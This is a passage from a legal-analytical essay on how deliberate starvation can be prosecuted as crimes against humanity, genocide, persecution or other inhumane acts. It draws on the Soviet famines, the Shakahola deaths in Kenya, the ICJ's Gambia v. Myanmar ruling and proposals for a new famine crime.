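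Civilians must also be the target of the attack. ICC judges, following the Yugoslavia tribunal, have said that civilians must be its primary object and not merely its incidental victims. That test comes from cases about wars, where the alternative target is an enemy army. In a peacetime case, defence lawyers would argue that the policy targeted the grain rather than civilians. A prosecutor could reply that taking food from someone who has nothing else to eat is an act against that person. No ICC judgment has settled this question, and the result of a prosecution could depend on it.

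Finally, the accused must know about the attack. The Elements of Crimes do not require knowledge of every detail of the plan, and if the attack is only beginning, it is enough that the accused meant to further it. A railway clerk who sends off grain wagons believing that the villages have kept enough to eat does not have this knowledge. A provincial party secretary who receives weekly reports of deaths and passes on orders to keep collecting grain almost certainly knows about the attack.

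### When doing nothing is a policy

Governments often let people starve without taking anything from them. Under the Elements of Crimes, a policy to commit an attack requires the state or organisation to "actively promote or encourage" it. A footnote adds that, in exceptional circumstances, a deliberate failure to act can implement such a policy if it is "consciously aimed at encouraging such attack", but that judges cannot infer a policy solely from the absence of action.

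Suppose that drought destroys the harvest in a district of 100,000 people, and the provincial governor has 8,000 tonnes of grain in store. A governor who never opens the reports from the district is negligent and has no policy towards it. A governor who reads them but saves the grain for the capital has made a choice that will kill people, but the aim is to prevent riots in the capital. If the governor writes on a report that the district voted for the opposition and should learn its lesson, the note is some evidence of a policy against the people who are starving.

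Even the vindictive governor fits the footnote awkwardly. The footnote best fits a government that keeps its police in barracks while a militia burns villages, because the militia commits the listed acts and the government's inaction encourages it. In the drought, no one else is attacking the district, so the governor's inaction has no attacker to encourage. The prosecutor would have to argue that withholding the grain is itself a series of killings, which again raises the unsettled question of when the ICC can punish omissions.

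The prosecutor's office made a similar distinction in February 2020, when it answered a complaint about Australia's detention of asylum seekers on Nauru and Manus Island. It thought the conditions appeared to amount to unlawful imprisonment and cruel treatment. But it saw too little evidence that Australia had mistreated the detainees as part of a policy to attack them, so it did not open an investigation. Australia's government had built and funded the system and had received years of reports about the conditions, so the case for finding a policy was stronger than in most famines caused by neglect.

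However, governments that neglect starving people seldom remain entirely passive for long. A government that wants to hide a famine may turn back relief ships, arrest doctors who report malnutrition or forbid newspapers to mention hunger. A prosecutor can combine these acts with the failure to send food. It is also harder for a government to blame a shortage of money when it refuses aid from others than when it fails to provide its own.

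### The Soviet famines as a test

In both Soviet famines that Luciano examines, the state took food and also failed to supply it. In 1932–33, between three and six million people died in Ukraine from starvation and related diseases. In Kazakhstan, 1.5 million people died between 1930 and 1933, including more than a third of all Kazakhs. The famine of 1946–47 killed between one and two million people in Ukraine, Russia, Belarus and Moldova.

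The earlier famine followed the collectivisation of farming, in which the state forced peasants to give up their land and animals and work on collective farms. The 44% rise in Ukraine's grain quota that Luciano reports is disputed. Historians using the Soviet archives report that Moscow lowered Ukraine's target several times from August 1932, and that it took less grain there than in the previous year, though from a much smaller harvest. The prosecution would not need to prove the disputed increase if it could show that collectors took more than people could spare. The Soviet Union also exported about 1.7 million tonnes of grain in 1932, enough to feed 8.5 million people for a year at 200 kg each.

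The authorities then made it harder for hungry people to find other food. A decree of 7 August 1932 imposed severe penalties, including death, for taking grain from collective farms, even a small amount to eat. Officials blacklisted farms and villages that missed their quotas. Blacklisted communities could not legally trade grain, flour or bread, and the police could arrest anyone who did. Officials could also make farmers who missed their quota give up fifteen times a normal month's grain. On 8 November Stalin telegraphed that no more goods would go to Ukrainian villages until peasants delivered their grain "honestly and conscientiously".

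The government also made it harder for peasants to leave. It introduced internal passports for city residents and denied them to peasants. It ordered police to stop Ukrainian peasants from entering Russia, where there was food, and to confiscate any food carried by those returning. By mid-March 1933 the police had sent more than 180,000 people back to their villages. In Kazakhstan, officials took livestock to feed Russian cities and blocked nomads' herding routes. About 90% of the animals died or disappeared, and the nomads lost most of their food.

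In 1946, drought and the destruction left by the war reduced the Soviet harvest. The government knew people were starving, yet it increased grain exports and enforced its requisitions. On 27 September it cut the number of people entitled to rations. It also kept restrictions on private trade and paid farmers very little for their produce. It refused to join the International Emergency Food Council, which organised relief, because members had to share their economic statistics. The economist Michael Ellman concluded that different priorities could have prevented the famine or made it much smaller, despite the drought.

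### What turned a grain programme into an attack

Luciano argues that both famines were attacks on the civilian population. The requisitions were widespread because they deprived most of the rural population across the country. They were systematic because senior leaders planned them, officials carried them out in a regular pattern, and the state committed large resources to them. A Yugoslavia tribunal judgment of 2000 also treated a political objective as a mark of a systematic attack, and Luciano identifies that objective as collectivisation, industrialisation and the creation of a communist state. The leaders knew of the attack because they had designed the policies and continued them after the famine was obvious.

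This shows that the programmes were organised and that the leaders knew their effects, but not quite that there was a policy "to commit such attack". Industrialising a country is a political objective that many governments have pursued without a famine. If an economic goal and knowledge of mass suffering were enough, a government that cut food subsidies to repay its debts could be attacking its own population. Luciano does not discuss the Elements' requirement that the state actively promote or encourage the attack, or say how to distinguish harsh economic policy from a policy of attack.

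The blacklists and travel bans help to fill this gap, because the need for grain does not fully explain them.

| Measure | 1932–33 | 1946–47 | What a defence lawyer could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking grain by force to meet targets | Yes | Yes | It fed the cities and paid for industry |
| Exporting grain during the famine | Yes | Yes | It earned credit or served foreign policy |
| Removing people from the ration lists | Not central | Yes | It saved scarce grain for essential workers |
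| Barring blacklisted villages from trade | Yes | No | It made farmers hand over hidden grain |
| Stopping hungry people from leaving | Yes | No new ban | It kept farm workers in place for the sowing |
| Confiscating food from people going home | Yes | No | It prevented illegal trade |

The last three explanations are weaker than the others. If a village has already lost its grain, stopping it from buying flour elsewhere produces no more grain. If the village is hiding grain, the blacklist works only because the inhabitants are hungry, so their hunger is the means of pressure and not a side effect. Keeping workers for the sowing is a possible reason to stop them from leaving, but a poor reason to take bread from someone walking back to the farm. These measures make it much easier to argue that Soviet leaders directed the policy against the villagers.

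The 1946–47 famine helps test how much the finding of an attack depends on blacklists and bans on movement, since Luciano's account of it includes no blacklists and no new ban. (Most collective farmers still had no internal passport, but many hungry people managed to travel to western Ukraine for bread.) Luciano still finds an attack, but part of the argument doesn't apply to this famine. Luciano cites the orders to stop Ukrainian peasants from entering Russia as evidence that the leaders were aware of the attack "in both famines", but those orders belong only to the earlier one. For 1946–47, better evidence is that the same leaders had seen in 1933 what happens when officials requisition grain after a poor harvest.

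Historians disagree about what the Soviet leaders intended in 1946. V. F. Zima considers the famine premeditated and punitive, a way for the state to regain the control over the countryside that it had lost during the war. Nicholas Ganson calls it "collateral damage" of an attempt to extract more from the peasants, without any special hostility towards them. If Zima is right, the hunger was an instrument of policy and there was probably an attack, whereas on Ganson's account the prosecutor has to argue that knowledge of the consequences is enough to make the policy an attack.

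That argument has some merit, because an attack consists of many listed acts, so a policy to commit an attack is a policy to commit those acts. A government that orders collectors to take the last food from people it knows will starve has ordered conduct that can amount to murder under Article 30. It would be strange to treat each requisition as a killing but not treat the decision to carry out thousands of them as a policy of killing. However, Article 30 concerns individual guilt, while the Elements separately require a policy with civilians as its object. A court that construes crimes strictly could well decide that foreseen deaths do not meet that requirement.

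On Luciano's evidence, the attack in 1932–33 seems clear from November 1932 at the latest, when the government cut off goods to the villages. Before then, the case depends more on other crimes. The state had deported about 1.8 million peasants in 1930 and 1931, and deportation is a listed act, so a prosecutor could treat collectivisation as an attack and the starvation as part of it. Without the blacklists, travel bans and deportations, the prosecution would have a much weaker case. It could still rely on armed collectors who took food from starving households, but an attack consisting only of exports and smaller rations would probably fail the policy test at the ICC.

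### Who besides a state can have such a policy

The Rome Statute also covers attacks under an "organisational policy" but does not define "organisation". The ICC's judges disagreed about what the word meant in 2010, when the prosecutor asked to investigate the violence that killed more than 1,100 people after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007. Politicians, businesspeople and local gangs had organised some of the attacks, and it was unclear whether they formed an organisation in the legal sense.

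Two of the three judges allowed the investigation. They thought that any group capable of acts that infringe basic human values counts as an organisation. They suggested several non-essential factors to consider, such as whether the group has a hierarchy, has the means to carry out a large attack, controls territory or exists mainly to commit crimes against civilians. Earlier ICC decisions, which Luciano cites, had also accepted both groups that govern a territory and any organisation capable of a widespread or systematic attack.

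Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented. He thought the organisation must resemble a state, with a common purpose over a long period, a command structure, the power to impose its policy on members and punish them, and the means to attack civilians on a large scale. He would have left criminal gangs and mobs to national courts. He feared the majority's test would turn many serious ordinary crimes into crimes against humanity. The majority answered that a private group can do as much harm as a state.

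In March 2014 the judges who convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga chose a test closer to the majority's. They held that an organisation need not resemble a state but must have enough resources and coordination to carry out the attack. This test usefully focuses on what a group can do. But carrying out an attack seems to prove that a group was capable of it, so the test may exclude almost nobody.

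A company can meet the capability test more easily than many militias because it has a hierarchy, money, employees it can discipline and plans that run for years. Kaul's test would exclude most companies, since they cannot attack a population on a large scale, but some have had powers close to those of a state. In the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, the ABIR company controlled the rubber trade over a large territory in the 1890s and employed its own armed guards, who held villagers hostage until relatives brought in rubber. Many hostages died of hunger. Such a company would probably count as an organisation under any of the tests.

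Most modern cases would depend on the policy instead. Suppose a private water company cuts off 50,000 households that have not paid their bills. If they can use a public well, there is hardship but probably no attack. If the company's guards also close the well, so that thirst will force people to pay, the measure resembles a Soviet blacklist. Wanting only the money should not be a complete defence for the company, because a policy can have a commercial motive and still use deprivation as its method.

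The ICC could try a company's executives but not the company itself. Some national courts can try both, though a company there is more likely to face charges for helping with someone else's attack than for carrying out its own. In January 2024, for example, France's highest court upheld a preliminary charge of complicity in crimes against humanity against the cement maker Lafarge. Lafarge had paid Islamic State to keep a factory running in Syria, and the alleged policy of attacking civilians was Islamic State's.

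### The deaths at Shakahola

A case in Kenya raises the same question about a church. In 2023 police began to find mass graves in the Shakahola forest in Kilifi County, where followers of the preacher Paul Mackenzie had starved themselves and their children to meet Jesus. Counts of the dead range from 429 to more than 530. *Kenya's Jonestown Moment*, an article published on the blog Justice in Conflict on 9 November 2026, discusses the case for calling the deaths crimes against humanity.

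On 19 October 2026 Kenya's High Court convicted all 29 defendants of murdering 190 children and one adult, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The judge rejected the defence that the victims had fasted to death voluntarily. Mackenzie faced a possible death sentence at a hearing on 6 November, according to Daily Sabah's *Kenyan starvation cult leader faces death penalty over 191 deaths* (2026). Prosecutors charged the defendants with ordinary murder under the Penal Code, so they did not have to prove an attack, an organisation or a policy.

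Much of the evidence would have helped them do so. A father testified in a separate terrorism case that elders had pressured him into depriving his eighteen-month-old daughter of food and water until she died. AllAfrica reported that the elders enforced the fast and monitored the deaths on Mackenzie's instructions. That suggests a chain of command and a plan, which should satisfy the capability test. Kaul's test would be harder to meet. The church could impose its rules on members in the forest, but it was small and did not govern anyone else.

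Consent is a more serious difficulty. According to Karani's *Deadly fast* (2026), the investigating officer told a court that Mackenzie and 192 others had made a suicide pact, and that members called the burials "weddings". An adult who freely stops eating is not a murder victim, and a prosecutor can count that death towards the attack only by showing coercion or some other listed crime. The children, however, could not give valid consent, and their deaths alone are numerous enough to form a course of conduct. Nothing in the Statute prevents an organisation's own followers from being the civilian population it attacks.

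Kenyan prosecutors are now testing the international charge on a smaller group of deaths. They accuse Mackenzie of inspiring a second round of fasting at Kwa Bi Nzaro, also in Kilifi, in which 52 people died in 2025 while he was in prison. Nation's *Why Paul Mackenzie and others are being charged with crimes against humanity* reports that he and his co-accused face 23 counts of murder as a crime against humanity, over the deaths of 23 children. The charges rest on Kenya's International Crimes Act, which brought the Rome Statute into national law. *Kwa Binzaro massacre* (Karani, 2026) reports that all the accused pleaded not guilty in March 2026.

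The smaller number of deaths makes a widespread attack harder to prove, so the prosecution may have to rely on evidence that the attack was systematic, or connect these deaths to those at Shakahola as one continuing attack. Mackenzie's imprisonment makes it harder to show that he directed anything. But by 2025 the leaders could hardly claim not to know what a total fast does to children. Nation reports that prosecutors have also filed 23 alternative counts of ordinary murder. The court can therefore still convict the accused of murdering the children even if it is not satisfied that the deaths were part of an attack on a civilian population.

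## Genocide, persecution and other inhumane acts

A prosecutor who cannot prove a mass killing can still consider several charges. Genocide requires neither a death nor an attack on civilians, but the prosecutor must prove that the accused intended to destroy a group. Persecution, murder and "other inhumane acts" are crimes against humanity, so each requires an attack on civilians. Of these three, "other inhumane acts" is the most useful charge when victims went hungry but survived.

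### Genocide by conditions of life

The 1948 Genocide Convention lists five acts that amount to genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy a protected group. Starvation fits best under Article II(c), which covers deliberately imposing living conditions "calculated" to physically destroy the group in whole or in part. Article 6(c) of the Rome Statute repeats this clause.

The diplomats who drafted the Genocide Convention's clause on destructive conditions of life were thinking partly of the Nazi ghettos, as Yousuf Syed Khan, a lawyer who has investigated starvation for UN inquiries, explains in the World Peace Foundation's *Rohingya Hunger as State Policy*. An early draft gave lack of proper food, hygiene and medical care as examples. The drafters removed the list to avoid accidentally excluding other methods. A footnote in the ICC's Elements of Crimes restores some examples, including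 deprivation of food or medical services and systematic expulsion from homes.

The Genocide Convention protects only national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, so a government that lets its poorest citizens starve to save money is not committing genocide. In 1946 the UN General Assembly included political groups in its description of genocide, but the Soviet Union and several other governments kept them out of the Convention.

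Just Security's *Genocide and Intent to Kill Revisited* separates the two kinds of intent that genocide requires. The accused must intend the underlying act, here imposing deadly conditions, and must also intend that act to contribute to the group's destruction. The group must be targeted "as such", meaning that the accused chose the victims because they belonged to it. Most judges and scholars think that oblique intent, which is foreseeing a result as virtually certain without aiming at it, is not enough for this. For example, an official may requisition a district's grain only for the export earnings, knowing that nearly everyone who will starve belongs to a religious minority. That may be extermination, but on the usual view it is not genocide.

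"Destroy" also has a narrow meaning. Under the dominant interpretation, which both sides accepted in the recent case over Myanmar, the accused must seek the group's physical or biological destruction (Deen-Racsmány 2026, *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”*). A government that closes a minority's schools and bans its language does not commit genocide by those measures alone, even if they end the minority's culture. Intent to destroy a substantial part of the group is enough.

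Starvation can be genocide even if no one dies. Suppose that the camp of 30,000 people where a ministry stopped all food for twelve days held an ethnic minority, and that the minister wanted to destroy that minority. Everyone survived, so there was no extermination, but the minister could still be guilty of genocide because the crime consists of imposing deadly conditions with that aim.

The prosecutor must still show that the conditions could destroy the group. The judges who convicted the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić in 2016 said courts should consider the nature of the conditions, how long they lasted and how vulnerable the victims were. A sealed camp with no food is a clear case. It is much harder to show that ten years of poor rations would destroy a group rather than leave it hungry and sick.

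In 2010, ICC judges approved a charge of genocide by deliberately inflicting destructive conditions of life when they issued a second warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. They cited evidence that government forces had contaminated wells and water pumps in Darfur towns where mainly Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa people lived. A year earlier, the judges had refused to include genocide in the first warrant because an intent to destroy was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The Appeals Chamber held that this standard was too strict for a warrant. No court has tried Bashir on the charge.

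### Was the Ukrainian famine genocide?

Few historians doubt that Soviet leaders imposed deadly conditions on rural Ukraine in the winter of 1932–33, when they blacklisted villages and stopped hungry people from leaving. The dispute over genocide is about why they did it. Genocide law protects national groups such as Ukrainians, but not peasants or "kulaks", the better-off peasants whom the state treated as class enemies. The starvation was therefore genocide if Stalin starved peasants because they were Ukrainian and wanted a substantial part of the nation to die, but a crime against humanity if he wanted their grain and they happened to be Ukrainian.

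Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide", thought it applied to the famine in Soviet Ukraine. In a 1953 speech he described the famine as one part of an attack on the Ukrainian nation, alongside the destruction of its intellectuals and its church. The historian Andrea Graziosi distinguishes a general Soviet famine, which began earlier, from a specifically Ukrainian one that Stalin's decisions produced from the autumn of 1932.

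There is good evidence that nationality mattered. In August 1932 Stalin wrote to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that "we may lose Ukraine". A decree of 14 December dealt with grain collection and Ukrainian nationalism together, and ended Ukrainian-language schooling in the Kuban, a part of southern Russia where many Ukrainians lived. The travel ban of January 1933 covered Ukraine and the region that included the Kuban.

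R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft worked through the Soviet grain records and found brutal and badly mistaken policies, but no programme of genocide against Ukrainians. People also starved in Russian districts along the Volga, and Moscow soon extended the travel ban there. Kazakhs lost a larger share of their people than Ukrainians did. The leadership also sent food aid to Ukraine from February 1933, though far too little. Michael Ellman thinks the leaders clearly committed crimes against humanity, but that whether they committed genocide depends on how strictly one defines the term.

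Official bodies have been more willing to call the famine genocide. In 2010 a court in Kyiv posthumously found Stalin and six other officials guilty of genocide. The European Parliament called the famine a crime against humanity in 2008 and genocide in 2022, although European politics had changed much more than the historical evidence in between.

The case for genocide is weakest on the required intent to destroy Ukrainians physically. The decrees on language and nationalism show that Stalin wanted to break Ukraine politically, but not that he wanted Ukrainians to die in large numbers and was not just accepting their deaths to get grain and obedience. The decision to trap people who were already starving is the best evidence that he wanted them to die. It makes genocide a serious possibility, but extracting grain and crushing resistance remain plausible explanations, so a court would probably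 find a crime against humanity more easily.

### How Myanmar denied food to the Rohingya

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. Khan identifies at least eight ways the Myanmar state deprived them of food over several decades. Most reduced what people could grow, earn or buy, which Sen called their entitlements, rather than destroying food.

The 1982 Citizenship Law left the Rohingya out of the 135 "national races" that Myanmar recognises and denied them secure rights to land. Officials could extract fees and bribes for registering livestock or issuing fishing permits. The Rohingya needed papers for even short journeys between villages, and one refugee described nine checkpoints in four kilometres. Curfews stopped them from fishing at the best hours.

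After violence between communities in June 2012, the authorities confined more than 128,000 people, mainly Rohingya, in camps. They could not farm, fish or trade there and depended on aid, which the state restricted. By 2016–17 the government had confiscated farming tools, required identity documents for access to farmland and restricted food deliveries by aid organisations.

In July 2017 the World Food Programme published an estimate that 80,500 children under five in the mainly Muslim areas of northern Rakhine, Myanmar, were wasting, or dangerously thin for their height. The government put pressure on the agency, which withdrew the assessment by October. Meanwhile the army began what it called clearance operations, burning villages and killing or taking livestock. About 740,000 people fled. Health workers who screened the new arrivals in Bangladesh found 145,000 malnourished children under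 five, including at least 14,000 who were severely malnourished.

The state then harvested the refugees' crops. Rakhine's agriculture minister confirmed the harvest of 45,000 acres of "ownerless Bengali land", and the authorities leased land to companies and to ethnic Rakhine farmers. Khan argues that a state does this only if it wants to destroy the conditions for the group's existence. This claim is too strong, because a government that wanted only to expel the Rohingya and keep their land would also have harvested the rice.

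The purpose of the earlier restrictions is also disputed. Khan connects them with the army's "Four Cuts" doctrine, which aims to cut insurgents off from food, funds, recruits and intelligence. This link is evidence of central planning, but it also suggests a military purpose. A UN fact-finding mission rejected the military explanation in 2019 because the restrictions had begun long before the conflict intensified. The mission treated the restrictions as one of several signs of genocidal intent.

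### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in November 2019, on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. From the start, it asked the Court for emergency measures to stop acts including "deprivation of food and other necessities of life" (quoted in the Court's *Application of the Genocide Convention*, 2020).

Before the ruling, Yuyun Wahyuningrum, a specialist in preventing atrocities, called Article II(c) the Convention's "forgotten clause" in the Lowy Institute's *Starvation as a weapon* and hoped that the judges would revive it. The Court had considered the clause in Bosnia's and Croatia's earlier cases against Serbia but had not found genocide under it.

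On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Becker and Trapp (2026) point out in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* that this was the first time the Court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. In 2007 it held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had committed it. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the judges accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 people died in Myanmar's operations. More than 700,000 people fled in 2017, and the army and its helpers wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages.

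In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice found three of the four kinds of genocidal act that The Gambia had alleged: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures intended to prevent births. It did not find the fourth, inflicting destructive conditions of life. According to *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026), the judges saw too little evidence that the restrictions on basic goods and essential services would lead to such conditions. The Court's first finding of genocide against a state therefore does not rest on starvation. The judgment deals with the conditions-of-life clause in 19 of its 646 paragraphs, and none of its headings mentions food.

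The difficulty was probably in showing that hunger would lead to the group's destruction. The Rohingya had lived under many of these restrictions for decades, and figures on thin children do not show how many people would have died. The evidence on food may also have been less developed than that on violence. IIMM's *ICJ*, a page from the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, lists nine analytical reports that the investigators gave the parties. One covers the destruction and seizure of land and property, but none is specifically about food.

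Khan warned that if the Court relied on formal famine thresholds, governments would have a reason to obstruct surveys. Analysts have never classified northern Rakhine as in famine, and the Convention does not require that classification. But a claimant needs some evidence of how deadly the conditions were, and a government that suppresses a nutrition survey makes that evidence harder to get.

The judges had no explicit statement of a plan to destroy the Rohingya, so they had to infer intent from what Myanmar did. Under the Court's established test, they could do so only if an intent to destroy was the only reasonable inference. They relied on four kinds of evidence:

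- Myanmar had discriminated against the Rohingya in law, spread hate speech about them, and targeted them in earlier military operations and displacements.
- Its forces attacked Rohingya villages and left other communities' areas nearby untouched. The authorities later organised the resettlement of other people on the cleared land.
- Soldiers committed extreme sexual violence and targeted children, which the judges found hard to explain except by the victims' membership of the group.
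- The operations were systematic and large. Security forces killed 1.2% of the Rohingya in the country and drove hundreds of thousands into camps in Bangladesh.

Some of the evidence Khan had stressed, such as the resettlement of Rohingya land, therefore helped to prove intent even though the starvation claim failed. Myanmar said it had been fighting the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The judges accepted that the attacks had happened but found many features of the operations inconsistent with counter-insurgency. They said they were "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces intended to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya population.

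The judges also held that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks, and failed to punish those responsible. By fourteen votes to one, they rejected the claim that it had directly and publicly incited genocide. Myanmar must investigate suspects, allow refugees to return safely and report on restitution and compensation within two years. Its government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

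### Genocide or ethnic cleansing

Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the Court's new approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They doubt that blurring the categories will strengthen the protection the Convention gives. Gerstein (2026), in *The Ethnic Cleansing-Genocide Nexus*, notes that ethnic cleansing is not a legal concept. The term generally refers to driving a group out of a territory by force, and the acts involved can amount to deportation, persecution or murder. A perpetrator of genocide wants the group to cease to exist, not merely to live somewhere else.

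The facts in Myanmar give this criticism serious weight. By the Court's figure, security forces killed 1.2% of the Rohingya, while the operations drove more than half of the group abroad. Burning villages and resettling the land is what one would expect from a government that wanted to drive the Rohingya out. The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had seriously violated human rights. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for the forces' conduct, so an intent to destroy could not be the only reasonable explanation.

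In *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (Justice in Conflict, 2026), Mark Kersten defends the majority's approach, though not in reply to Cohen and Shany. He points out that an army can fight insurgents, want civilians to leave and want to destroy part of the group, all at the same time. The Court accepted that a military aim does not rule out genocide. It also held that genocide has no minimum number of victims, and that Myanmar could have had genocidal intent without taking every opportunity to kill.

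Kersten is right that motives can coexist, but this does not fully answer the dissent, because it does not prove that an intent to destroy existed alongside an intent to expel. The majority needed evidence that expulsion could not explain, and its best evidence was the killing of babies and small children, some of whom soldiers threw into a river. Even that is debatable, because an army can kill children to terrify everyone else into leaving. The majority's conclusion is defensible, but the nine-to-six vote suggests that judges will find the line between genocide and expulsion hard to apply.

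The Court did not treat every abuse as genocide, and it was strict about the conditions-of-life clause, which matters most for starvation. A slow policy of deprivation usually has a plausible purpose other than destroying the group, such as saving money, feeding an army or taking land. It will therefore usually be very hard to show that genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference, unless there is also direct violence against the group or a record of what the leaders wanted.

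### Persecution and the choice of victims

Persecution also concerns groups, but the prosecutor does not have to prove intent to destroy them. The Rome Statute defines it as the intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights because of a group's identity. Protected groups include political, national, ethnic, cultural, religious and gender groups, and others that international law universally recognises. A government that cuts the rations of opposition districts can therefore commit persecution, though not genocide. The statute does not list poverty, and a prosecutor would have trouble arguing that it qualifies.

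The accused must have chosen the victims because of their identity. A policy that happens to hurt one group more than others is not enough. Suppose a water ministry can divert either of two rivers. If it diverts the northern one because the pipeline is half the price, there is no discriminatory intent, even if most farmers in the north belong to a minority. If the pipelines cost the same and the minister chooses the north because "those people" can do without, the same loss of water could be persecution. Records of the options that officials rejected may therefore be as important as evidence of hunger.

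At the ICC, persecution must also be connected with another listed act or with any other crime the court can try. The connected crime could be starvation as a method of warfare during a war, or murder or another inhumane act in peacetime. This requirement prevents a prosecutor from charging discrimination as persecution when it has no link to violence or comparable harm.

The Gaza warrants that ICC judges issued in November 2024 included the crime of persecution. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the deprivation had violated rights including life and health, and that the accused had targeted Gaza's people on political or national grounds, or both. In the same month the court's prosecutor requested a warrant for Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded Myanmar's army in 2017. The proposed charges were deportation and persecution of the Rohingya, and did not include genocide. The court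 can exercise jurisdiction even though Myanmar is not a member, because the deportation ended in Bangladesh, which is.

### Murder and the people who survive

Murder has the simplest elements of these crimes. The accused must have caused at least one death as part of an attack on civilians. Murder therefore suits a case in which doctors can trace a few deaths to hunger but nobody can estimate the total. The victims can belong to any group. At the ICC, the accused must have wanted the death or been virtually certain that it would follow, but judges at the Cambodian tribunal accepted recklessness.

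Most people who go hungry in a famine survive it. A child who has starved for months may be stunted for life or do worse at school, and a murder charge does not cover that harm. Article 7(1)(k) of the Rome Statute covers "other inhumane acts" that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to the body or to mental or physical health. Great suffering is enough by itself, so the charge can apply to the starvation of people who survived, and they can testify about it.

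The mental element is also easier to prove for other inhumane acts than for murder. Suppose an official halves a district's food for six months, thinking there is a 60% chance that people will die but certain that tens of thousands will become dangerously thin. On the strict reading of Article 30, the official is not guilty of murder but does intend the suffering. The prosecutor must also show that the official knew the facts that made the act inhumane, such as the size of the ration and the lack of other food, but not that the official considered it inhumane.

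In Cambodia, judges convicted Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan of other inhumane acts over the evacuation of Phnom Penh, including the conditions in which soldiers drove people out. The appeal judges upheld those convictions but overturned the findings of extermination. In the Gaza case, the ICC judges applied the same charge to restrictions on medical supplies. They referred to surgeons who had to operate on wounded people, including children, without anaesthetic.

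The charge of "other inhumane acts" has limits, because an open-ended crime gives people little warning of what it forbids. The act must be similar in nature and gravity to the other listed crimes against humanity, such as murder, torture and enslavement. In a 2012 decision on Kenya, ICC judges warned against using the category to expand crimes against humanity uncritically. Prolonged, severe hunger should meet the similarity requirement, since it can cause as much pain and lasting injury as torture.

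### The crimes compared

The table gives the requirements under the Rome Statute. For the four crimes against humanity, the accused must also know of the attack on civilians or intend to further it.

| Crime | Context | Victims | Result | Mental state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation (war crime) | Armed conflict | Civilians | Loss of objects indispensable to survival; no death needed | Intent to starve civilians as a method of warfare; lawyers dispute whether oblique intent is enough |
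| Genocide by conditions of life | War or peace; a clear pattern of similar acts, or an act that could itself destroy the group | Members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group | Conditions capable of destroying at least part of the group; no death needed | Direct intent to destroy the group, or a substantial part of it, as such |
| Extermination (crime against humanity) | Attack on civilians, in war or peace | Any civilians | At least one death, as part of a mass killing | Direct or, probably, oblique intent to kill; awareness of the mass killing |
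| Murder (crime against humanity) | Attack on civilians, in war or peace | Any civilians | At least one death | Direct or oblique intent to kill |
| Persecution (crime against humanity) | Attack on civilians, and a link to another listed act or crime | People with a shared political, national, ethnic, religious, gender or similar identity | Severe loss of fundamental rights; no death needed | Intent to deprive people of rights because of their identity |
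| Other inhumane acts (crime against humanity) | Attack on civilians, in war or peace | Any civilians | Great suffering or serious injury; no death needed | Direct or oblique intent to cause the suffering or injury |

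## Famine-crimes scholarship and the proposed crime of starvation

In peacetime, a prosecutor cannot charge an official with starvation as such, only with killing people, persecuting them or causing them great suffering, each of which has its own requirements. Some scholars have long argued that causing a famine should be a crime in its own right. In November 2025 a group of lawyers drafted a crime of starvation for a planned treaty on crimes against humanity, and by the following spring at least three governments had proposed starvation clauses.

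### Marcus's four degrees

Alex de Waal used *Famine Crimes* as the title of a 1997 book on politics and relief in Africa. David Marcus turned the phrase into a legal proposal in *Famine Crimes in International Law* (2003). He called conduct "faminogenic" if it creates a famine or helps to create one, and ranked the conduct of governments in four degrees, starting with the worst:

- **First degree:** the government deliberately uses hunger to exterminate a population it finds troublesome.
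- **Second degree:** the government's policies cause a famine, and it recklessly continues them after learning that people are starving.
- **Third degree:** an authoritarian government has the means to relieve a food crisis but is indifferent and does nothing.
- **Fourth degree:** an incompetent or corrupt government faces a drought or a jump in prices and cannot respond effectively.

Marcus wanted international law to punish only the first two, and proposed a crime for each. The more serious crime would be knowingly creating or prolonging conditions that lead to the starvation of a significant number of people. The lesser crime would be recklessly ignoring evidence that the policies for which a person is responsible are having that effect.

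These definitions don't quite match the scale. A minister who learns that a grain levy is starving people and keeps collecting it fits the second degree, but is also knowingly prolonging starvation, which is the more serious crime. The lesser crime would mainly cover officials who don't read the reports from clinics.

Marcus rests the argument on three case studies, including the Soviet famine in Ukraine and the Ethiopian famine of 1983–85. In Ethiopia, drought struck while Mengistu Haile Mariam's military government was fighting rebels in the north. Government aircraft bombed markets, soldiers burned crops, and officials kept most relief out of rebel areas. Ethiopia's acting foreign minister told an American diplomat that food was a major part of the strategy against the secessionists. Estimates of the death toll range from about 400,000 to a million. Much of this conduct would now fit the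 war crime of starvation, so the Ethiopian case is weak evidence that the law needs a new crime.

The third case, North Korea in the 1990s, is better evidence. The country lost its cheap fuel and fertiliser when the Soviet Union collapsed, and floods ruined the harvest in 1995. Most townspeople depended on state rations. The government cut supplies to the north-east early in the famine, restricted travel, and bought less food abroad once foreign aid arrived. Estimates of the death toll range from a few hundred thousand to more than two million. No war was being fought, the government had not caused the whole shortage, and it probably cared more about its own survival than about whether these people lived or died.

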